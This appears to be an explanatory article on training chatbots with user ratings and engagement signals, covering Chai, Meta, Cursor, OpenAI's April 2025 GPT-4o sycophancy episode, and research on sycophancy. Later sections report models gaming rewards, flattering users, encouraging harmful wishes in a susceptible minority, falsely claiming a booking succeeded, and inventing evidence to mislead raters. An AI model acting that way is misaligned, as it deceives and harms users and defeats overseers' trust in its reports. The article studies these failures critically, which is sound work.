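
### How much 5,000 votes can show

If a model wins a share $p$ of $n$ independent votes, the 95% margin of error on its win rate is about

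$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 5,000 votes and a win rate near 50%, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points either way. Halving it would take 20,000 votes. Chai reports results as Elo ratings, a system from chess that puts Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale. A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning. The margin of 1.4 percentage points corresponds to about 10 Elo points.

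The real margin is wider if some users vote many times. Suppose 500 people cast 10 votes each, and votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The 5,000 votes then contain about as much information as 2,600 independent ones, and the margin grows to 1.9 points. Spreading the votes over several opponents also makes the result against each one less certain.

Testing many models also makes it easier to mistake chance for improvement. If a team tests 100 new models in a week and all of them are exactly as good as the current one, the highest-scoring model will still have a win rate of about 51.8% on average, which looks like a clear improvement. The team can avoid most such mistakes by testing the winner again on new votes before adopting it.

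A 30-day retention test is slow because the outcome takes 30 days to observe. It doesn't necessarily need many more users. If 30% of users are still active after 30 days, comparing two groups of 5,000 gives a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points on the difference.

### Cheaper reinforcement learning in 2026

Reinforcement learning has become much easier for small teams since Beauchamp's interview. One reason is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Apart from a constant scale, a weight matrix $W$ becomes

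$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 64, $B$ has 64 columns and $A$ has 64 rows, so together they contain about 524,000 weights, or 3% as many. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training only $B$ and $A$ reduces the memory for weights and optimiser from 128 GB to about 19 GB, which fits on a single GPU. Switching the adapter off restores the starting model, so the team doesn't need a separate copy as a reference.

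John Schulman and colleagues (2025) at Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank 1, which gives the example above only 8,192 trainable weights. The developer kalomaze explains in *RL Learning with LoRA* that adapters struggle mainly when the training data contain a lot of new information. That can happen in SFT, but a reward of "correct" or "incorrect" provides very little information per response. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing these results with its open training library TRL, LoRA uses about 67% as much compute as full fine-tuning.

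Chaudhry's comparison, in which GRPO beat tuned filtering, shows what one researcher can now do. Every job ran on a single H100, using TRL and LoRA. A GRPO run on the curated prompts took about eight hours, so it could finish overnight. The whole study used 253 GPU-hours, which would cost about $760 at an assumed $3 an hour. An AI coding assistant wrote much of the surrounding software, including the data pipeline and evaluation code.

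Rejection-sampling fine-tuning saved little compute over GRPO in this study once the search for good settings was included. On the curated prompts, training and evaluation took 26.3 GPU-hours for rejection sampling and 29.4 for GRPO. A single rejection-sampling run was about four times as fast as a GRPO run, but the search for settings used up most of the difference. The rejection-sampling total also excludes the time needed to generate its responses.

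Hosted services such as Tinker manage the GPUs for the team. On the mixed prompts, Chaudhry's GRPO runs each trained on about 23 million tokens. At Tinker's prices, generating and training on that many tokens would cost about $24 with Qwen3-8B, $220 with Qwen3.8-27B and $1,300 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Beam, another cloud provider, estimates that for small models Tinker costs two to four times as much as the GPU time alone. A team that runs only a few experiments may still save money by not setting up and maintaining its own system.

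Other small teams report similar progress. VentureBeat reports that a Stanford laboratory used Tinker to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to convert chemical names into formulas, raising its accuracy from 15% to 50%. Siri's *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes taking a 3-billion-parameter model through a full post-training pipeline on one machine, using an openly published recipe.

The low cost partly depends on someone else having already found good settings. Chaudhry took GRPO's settings largely from earlier work on the same task. Cheng and colleagues, who were training a model to reason in a language with no existing reasoning data, used LoRA in the runs that collapsed. Hosted services haven't removed this risk. Thinking Machines warns in *What's new* that runs can fail when the policy that generates responses drifts from the one being trained, and has released an experimental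 algorithm to prevent this.

Most of these examples also have answers that a program can check. A companion chatbot's replies can't be checked this way, so a team that wants to use reinforcement learning still has to build a reward model first. Best-of-N remains the quickest way to test a reward model on real users.

### A faster loop and a shorter horizon

Chai made its loop faster by changing what it measured. Users can compare two replies in seconds, but finding out whether they still use the app after a month takes a month. Predictions of whether a user will answer the next message can also be checked quickly. But such measures can mislead. Beauchamp said that he could make any model 20% funnier by training it to swear, and asked whether that was a real or a superficial improvement in quality.

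Suppose a team adopts 40 changes in a quarter because each won a quick test of user ratings. If the changes raise 30-day retention by an average of 0.1 percentage points each, the team gains four points, which would be hard to match with three slow tests. If they lower retention by the same amount, the team loses four points. Ratings go up in both cases, so the team needs a slower test to tell whether retention is rising or falling.

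## What have companies gained by training on user ratings and engagement?

Companies have gained more positive reactions, longer conversations and, in a 30-day experiment by Chai, about 30% more returning users. Chai's reward model was trained directly on user behaviour. Meta has published more detailed tests, but its most successful character models were trained mainly on data from paid annotators, so only part of their gains can have come from user feedback.

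### How user behaviour becomes a label

Developers decide which user behaviour counts as approval, then label each response 1 if that behaviour follows it and 0 if it doesn't. They train a classifier to predict the label from the conversation and the response, usually with the same binary cross-entropy loss as an outcome reward model.

The table lists the common signals. The figure for hearts describes Meta's AI assistant and comes from *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The other figures come from a blog post by Chai Research, whose app was serving 70 million responses a day.

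| Signal | A response gets the label 1 if the user… | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | taps the thumbs-up | – |
| Heart | adds a heart emoji | 0.1% of responses |
| Star rating | gives it at least a chosen number of stars | 1% of responses have a rating |
| Regeneration | doesn't ask for a different response | Users regenerate about 20% |
| Edit | doesn't rewrite the response | Users edit 3% |
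| Continuation | replies within 10 minutes (Meta) or sends at least K more messages (Chai) | Every response gets a label |

Retention is missing because it measures whether a user stays. Someone who is still active after 30 days may have read hundreds of responses, and retention doesn't show which ones were good. Companies therefore mostly use it to test whole models.

Because 99.9% of responses don't get a heart, a missing one is weak evidence of low quality. The labels also come from separate conversations, so a thumbs-up may reflect an easy question or a good earlier reply. Han and colleagues estimated how much accuracy is lost without direct comparisons by taking Anthropic's preference pairs and discarding one response from each. A classifier trained on the remaining responses was only 3% less accurate at picking preferred responses than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full pairs.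 However, annotators had made those labels by comparing two responses, so the test leaves out most of the noise in real user reactions.

### Chai's 30-day experiment

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues tested an early version of Chai's best-of-N system in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). The chatbot was the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, fine-tuned on novels. It generated four candidates for each reply, and a 124-million-parameter reward model built on GPT-2 chose one.

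The best reward model combined two labels. A response counted as good if the user sent at least two more messages and didn't regenerate it. For example, if a conversation has 11 replies and the user regenerates the fourth, that reply gets the label 0. The last two also get 0 because the user sent fewer than two messages after them, and the other eight get 1.

Chai first ran short tests, usually 12 hours long, to measure average conversation length. It then ran a 30-day test with separate groups of at least 10,000 new users. The table compares the chatbot using each of three reward models with the same chatbot using none.

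| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users had stayed without a reward model, a 30% gain would mean that 13% stayed with one. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

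The model that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention. A team that relied on the quick test of conversation length would have chosen it and lost more than half of the available retention gain. The paper's abstract obscures this by reporting that conversations grew by up to 70% and that this "translates to" a retention gain of over 30%, when the model with that retention gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

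The short tests also showed what makes such a reward model better. Ten times as much training data added 11.4 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times as large added 5.0. Choosing from 16 candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by another 13.6%. But conversations became 3% shorter when Chai delayed replies by one second and 6% shorter when it delayed them by two, so extra candidates help only if the system can generate them quickly.

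Star ratings were less useful, partly because users gave 84% of rated messages the maximum of four stars. Avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding excellent ones. A reward model that predicted whether a message would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one that predicted whether it would get four lengthened them by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error.

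Chai's baseline, a small model that had not been trained on human preferences, was weak by later standards, so almost any sensible reward model might have improved it. The gain carried over to another version of GPT-J with different fine-tuning, but the experiment doesn't show how much user signals would add to a model that has already had modern post-training.

### Training Meta's assistant to earn hearts

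Han and colleagues started from a much stronger model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B. They chose hearts as their signal because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return. A 10-percentage-point higher rate of giving hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. This is only a correlation, since people who already like a product may both react more and come back more.

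A classifier was trained on a million responses, 100,000 of which had received hearts from users. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score predicted changes in the share of responses that received hearts, with a correlation of 0.95. None of those versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the result supports using the classifier to check new models more than it supports training on its scores.

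The team then trained three models by repeatedly sampling four responses and training on the best one. All three used the same weights for the helpfulness and safety rewards but different weights for hearts. Each model answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
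| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The largest gain raised the assistant's hearts per million responses from about 1,000 to 1,280. The smaller gain has a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%, which should probably be wider because the calculation treats reactions from the same user as independent.

The helpfulness score comes from a Bradley–Terry model trained on annotators' preferences. Han and colleagues describe the drop from 1.53 to 1.28 as 16%, but these scores have no natural zero, so the percentage means little. If the model is well calibrated, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time.

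Most of the change was in tone, with responses becoming more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. The model trained hardest on hearts sometimes said goodbye in turn after turn to a user who hadn't asked to leave. This happened because users often add a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both heart-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Chai's continuation label would have penalised replies that ended conversations, so two plausible measures of satisfaction can push a model in opposite directions.

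Han and colleagues don't report whether retention rose, although the link with retention was their reason for choosing hearts.

### CharacterFlywheel

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed the other eight by spring 2025.

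The main reward came from *preference models* trained on annotators' judgements of which response was more engaging. Meta also trained smaller classifiers to predict five user signals: continuation, hearts, thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs and written feedback. It planned to use their predictions as auxiliary rewards.

For each version, Meta built a new fine-tuning dataset by rejection sampling. It took prompts from recent user conversations and filtered them for privacy, safety and variety. For each prompt, it sampled responses from the most suitable model in a pool and kept the best one only if its score reached a threshold. The pool included models with 405 billion parameters, although Meta deploys only the 70-billion-parameter ones.

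Meta combined these responses with other data for SFT on Llama 3.1 70B. It then used a small amount of DPO to fix urgent safety and style problems, followed by reinforcement learning.

In each seven-day A/B test, Meta sent about 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one, and measured two kinds of engagement. *Breadth* is the average share of the test's periods in which a user was active. *Depth* is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. Depth can rise without anyone using the product more. For example, if half of users send 10 messages and half send two, the average is six. If everyone in the second group leaves because of the new model, the average rises to 10. Breadth would fall, so the two figures need to be read together.

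The table shows the results with 95% margins. The last two columns show how often each of two reward models preferred the new version's responses to the previous version's. One reward model was trained on users' conversations and the other on internal conversations, mostly with testers and annotators.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
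| 8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

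Six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, according to the figures from Nie and colleagues, although they write that seven did. Each measure improved in seven versions, but version 8 lost breadth and version 12 lost depth. Versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 made statistically significant gains on both.

Some of these gains came from adding image generation. Version 9 could generate images on request, and Nie and colleagues attribute its whole improvement, a 1.7% gain in breadth, to this feature. Version 10 could also add images without being asked, which they call the main source of its new engagement.

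A one-week test may also misrepresent lasting gains, because users may briefly enjoy a change because it is new, or dislike it because it is unfamiliar. MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* reports that long-term users of Talkie, the company's role-play app, complained when a new model changed a character's voice. Some switched back to the old model even when MiniMax considered the new one better.

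### Why Meta kept only two user signals

Meta kept the continuation and thumbs-up classifiers from its original five because they gave the most consistent results. In a small study, their scores correlated strongly with the preference model's and mostly rose from version 7 to version 12. But Meta used them only to help rank candidates in rejection sampling, and did not train the policy directly on their scores.

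Nie and colleagues found several biases that a policy could exploit. Users often give the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the classifiers scored long answers higher than questions. Users also give thumbs-ups at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common. The same timing effect taught Meta's assistant to say goodbye. The classifiers also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user seemed before the response.

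The share of positive labels also varies by topic. Suppose users approve of 90% of replies in romantic role-play and 50% of generated images. A classifier can then predict approval fairly well just by recognising the topic. Such a classifier would be little help in choosing between two replies to the same message, and a policy trained on its scores might learn to steer conversations towards romance.

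Selecting data limits the damage, because each round can shift the policy only a limited amount. MiniMax reached a similar conclusion after its models, trained on raw conversation turns, session length or likes, drifted towards clickbait or bland, average replies. It now takes signals from hired annotators who use the app as customers would, adjusts for differences in their habits, and discards examples that fall below a quality standard. In its analysis, session length predicted satisfaction better than the number of turns, the measure Chai's early tests had tried to increase.

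### What went wrong with version 12

Version 12 looked like Meta's best model based on the reward model trained on user traffic, which scored it above version 11 in 70.7% of comparisons. The reward model trained on internal traffic scored it higher in only 43.7%. In the A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell.

Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had over-optimised the reward model for user traffic. Meta used the pairwise preference model as a second check, but it also failed to detect the problem and gave version 12 a win rate of 66.8%. It started from the same weights as the main reward model and was trained on the same kind of comparisons, so the two models probably shared many errors. Nie and colleagues also mention excessive emoji use, but their table shows the share of responses with emoji rising only from 15.9% to 16.7% between versions 11 and 12.

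After this failure, Meta set a ceiling of 65% for reward-model win rates, with 60% as the ideal. The evidence for the 65% ceiling is weak. Version 11 had already succeeded with a win rate of 66.5% on user traffic. Version 14, which Meta trained after setting the ceiling, reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth of all eight versions.

The gap between the win rates under the two reward models separates version 12 from the others more clearly. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. Any threshold is partly a guess because only one version clearly failed, but a large gap at least gives a team a reason to inspect the responses before deploying a model.

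### Fresh prompts, GRPO and prompt selection

Meta also used live A/B tests to compare training choices. In one, it trained the same checkpoint once on prompts from conversations with the latest model and once on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Training on the newer prompts led to 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

The earlier comparisons of online and offline training varied the source of the responses. Here the policy wrote new responses in both cases, and only the preceding conversations differed. A chat model partly writes the conversations it continues, so old conversations can prepare it for situations it no longer creates. The preference models also needed fresh data. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 was 72.5% accurate on new pairs from its latest batch but 57.2% accurate on October's pairs. Retraining with the October data raised its accuracy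 on October's pairs to 72.1%.

In another test, GRPO gave 1.5% more breadth than online DPO when both started with the same model and data. Nie and colleagues suggest that GRPO does better because it uses the scores of all sampled responses. The difference is small and they give no margin of error, so it is reasonably consistent with Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that the two methods perform about equally on fresh samples.

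Meta first looked for difficult prompts by picking those with the lowest average reward. But long conversations tended to score lower whatever their quality, and this rule selected four times too many romantic and role-play prompts. Meta then switched to prompts whose responses varied most in score. This avoids comparing scores between prompts, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't support.

Fixing the reward model did not always fix the policy either. Meta removed all emoji from responses before scoring them, so adding more could not raise the score. The average number of emoji per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps, apparently because the policy copied the style of earlier turns.

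### Accepted code and written complaints

Some products have signals that are closer to usefulness. Cursor, a code editor, suggests edits that programmers can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simple reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

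$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore gets the most reward on average by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. Cursor used a more complicated version of this reward and collected fresh data from users every 1.5 to 2 hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and their acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the benefit was mostly fewer interruptions.

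Cursor also trains Composer, its coding agent, on user responses. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that 2.3% more of its edits stayed in users' code and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%. Composer also became 10% faster, which may explain some of the drop in complaints. This reward also had loopholes. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid making bad edits, and Cursor had to change the reward to stop it from editing less and less. In Meta's data, by contrast, the thumbs-up signal discouraged clarifying questions.

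Users also explain in words what they want changed. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, classified user messages in WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 26.5% of the messages, the user tried a request again and gave some feedback, while only 1.25% were praise. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite its responses using this feedback, then ran DPO with the rewrite as the preferred response. The trained model did better on tests of personalisation and instruction-following, and in a study with human raters. They did not test it in a live product.

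### What these metrics leave out

None of these metrics measures whether a response was true or left the user better off. Han and colleagues found that their heart classifier was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, so they considered it useful only for improving tone and style.

Continued conversation is especially hard to interpret. In WildChat, 83% of user messages after the fifth turn were new attempts with feedback. These users kept writing because they didn't yet have what they wanted, but a continuation label would count most of the earlier responses as successes. On a companion app, someone may keep writing because they are enjoying a story or because they have nobody else to talk to, and the label is the same in either case.

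The averages can also leave out the heaviest users. Chai excluded conversations of more than 100 messages from its measure of length because a few very long ones made the average unstable. This was statistically sensible, but about 1.2% of conversations on the app ran to more than 500 messages, and the results would not show any effect of such heavy use on people's lives.

Retention comes closer to a considered judgement, since users who dislike a product can leave. But users can also stay out of a habit they would rather break, and retention figures count them the same as users who value the service. Meta lists well-being as one purpose of its AI characters, yet the published A/B tests measure only breadth and depth of engagement.

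## What goes wrong when short-term user ratings are the target, and what helps?

Training on quick ratings can make a model more agreeable than is good for its users. The argument has three premises:

1. Users rate a reply before they know its consequences.
2. At that moment, an agreeable reply tends to get a better rating than a candid one, even when the candid one would serve the user better.
3. Training makes a model produce more of whatever gets good ratings.

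*Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, similarly warns that echoing a user's beliefs or encouraging a risky plan tends to score well in the short term.

Users rate most personal advice before they know how it turned out, but this isn't true of every kind of response. A programmer can run a suggested edit before rating it, while someone who asks whether to leave a job may give a thumbs-up months before learning whether the advice was good.

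The premise about training needs a condition. For the best policy under a reward $r$ and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, weakening the penalty changes the average level of any trait $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[a(y)] = \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi}\big(a(y),\, r(x,y)\big)$$

Training makes a model more agreeable if its more agreeable replies tend to score higher. Even when raters like agreement for its own sake, these replies may tend to score lower, for example because they also contain more mistakes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the problem to flaws in human feedback, which can lead training to favour agreement over correctness.

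Most developers combine ratings with other rewards, so the outcome also depends on the weights. Suppose a candid reply scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0 on predicted thumbs-ups, while an agreeable reply scores 0.6 and 1.0. If thumbs have a share $w$ of the total weight, the agreeable reply wins when

$$0.6(1-w) + w > 1-w, \quad \text{or} \quad w > \frac{0.4}{1.4} \approx 0.29$$

The last column shows how often the best policy would write the candid reply if both replies start out equally likely and β is 0.1.

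| Weight on thumbs | Candid reply's score | Agreeable reply's score | Share of candid replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 93% |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 5% |

Best-of-N sampling would switch abruptly from one reply to the other at 29%. A policy trained with a KL penalty shifts gradually, so it writes more agreeable replies well before that point.

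Two changes that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. The candid reply still wins if thumbs have a weight of 0.2, or if thumbs have no weight and some other change halves the reply's lead on the main reward from 0.4 to 0.2. With both changes, the agreeable reply wins, because the smaller lead lowers the switching point to a thumbs weight of 0.17.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

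Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that combined several candidate improvements, including ones related to user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

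OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy. It decided to launch the model based on the favourable test results, despite the testers' subjective doubts.

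The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's system message that night to reduce the damage and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

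In its longer account, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised several changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

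OpenAI does not give the weight of the thumbs signal or report a version of the model trained without it. It says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the failure came from the thumbs signal and how much from the other changes.

The episode differs from ordinary over-optimisation because real users liked the replies. KL penalties and ensembles can limit errors in predicting what users will like, but they help little when the problem is what users like.

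### Do people really prefer agreement?

On average, raters prefer responses that agree with the user, but only slightly, and the preference depends a great deal on who is rating and what the user has claimed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict which response annotators had chosen. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthful responses had an advantage too.

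The Anthropic team also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above an unexplained correction 95% of the time, probably in part because the persuasive reply had more detail. When the correction explained the error, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access showed a similar pattern. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and users who do might be harder to persuade.

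Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N sampling with up to 32 responses made the language model less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested, while reinforcement learning made it more likely to praise work the user liked. The covariance condition is consistent with both results, because a reward model can give higher scores both for truth and for agreement with the user. Which has the larger effect depends on the prompts and the language model's replies.

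Agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta separated agreement with correct claims from agreement with wrong ones, using a language model to grade both the user's claim and the response's agreement with it. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed with the user more than the other response did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

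| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate. The exception is Chatbot Arena, which is the closest of the three to a thumbs-up button because people vote on replies to their own messages. There the preference was strongest when the user had made a mistaken moral claim, and it was about twice as large for high-stakes claims as for low-stakes ones (16.3 points against 7.8). The figure of 23.4 may be imprecise, because the study reports any category with more than 100 pairs, and the margin of error with about 100 pairs would be about 13 points.

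### Sycophancy before any ratings

Ratings can't be the only cause, because models are sycophantic before preference training begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on the published checkpoints of SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. One measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, another how often it mirrors the user's opinions, and the third how much it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. These are averages over the three models:

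| Test | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Mirroring opinions | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Protecting self-image | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. SFT had a much larger effect on the two social measures. Olmo 3's mirroring of opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses no user ratings.

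*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier evidence conflicts on whether pretrained models are sycophantic. One study found that they were, but the result did not replicate on OpenAI's base models.

Yang and colleagues' findings are good evidence that a model can become sycophantic without preference training, but much weaker evidence about the effect of training on thumbs-ups. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 learned from preference pairs labelled by AI judges or by a rule about model size, so users' liking for agreement had no direct influence on them. Some of the sycophancy in the SFT data may also come indirectly from preference training, since other post-trained models wrote many of the responses.

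### Manipulating a small minority

Sycophancy may be a mild result of training on user ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for worse results in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. In each round, they used KTO to train the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then collected new conversations.

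| Setting | What the simulated users rated well | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant first experience | Leave out the drawbacks |
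| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. They also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the one with 27 billion parameters.

Not every user would reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Even when as few as 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

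Average ratings can hide harm to a small group of users. Suppose 98% of users approve of sensible advice and 2% approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sensible advice gets a thumbs-up from 98% of users. A model that instead encourages the susceptible 2% gets a thumbs-up from everyone, so an A/B test would show the harm to those users as an improvement of two percentage points.

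The main limitation is that the users were simulated. The experiment shows what training does if some people reward harmful replies, but not how many real people would. The simulation also gave the model clues to each user's character, though the model's targeting did not depend on users being described as gullible. In real systems, a user's earlier messages or the model's stored memories of them may contain similar clues. By contrast, paid annotators are usually anonymous to the model, so it can't tailor its replies to their individual weaknesses.

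### Persuading raters of wrong answers

Ratings can also reward a wrong answer that looks right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. Human raters had three minutes to judge an answer and ten minutes to judge a program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

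| Task | Change in human approval | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. On questions about stories, they learned to invent more convincing evidence, and on programming tasks, they wrote tangled code that passed raters' simple tests.

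These results need a large correction. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, an ICLR Blogposts article by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, reports serious flaws in the story experiments. The software cut each story off so early that in 86% to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward models were never given the story, so they could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. The software also cut short about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task.

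Chandna and his co-authors reran the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full story and using the newer Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the signs of reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the story again and kept Llama 3.1, the model hardly improved, but its accuracy didn't fall. They did not repeat the human study or retest the other two rows of the table.

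The original figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. They may still apply to a narrower case, where neither the model nor the rater can check the answer and a persuasive argument is the only way to earn a reward. This can easily happen when a user asks for a quick opinion on an illness or a lawsuit. When the model has the facts and the reward depends on them, becoming accurate seems to be the easier way to score well.

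### What agreeable replies do to people

So far the harm to users has been assumed. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured it in three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot. Half got a chatbot that endorsed their behaviour, and half got one that disapproved of it.

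Afterwards, people who had used the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies more highly, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. A warmer or colder tone made no significant difference to how participants judged themselves, and neither did telling them that the advice came from a person.

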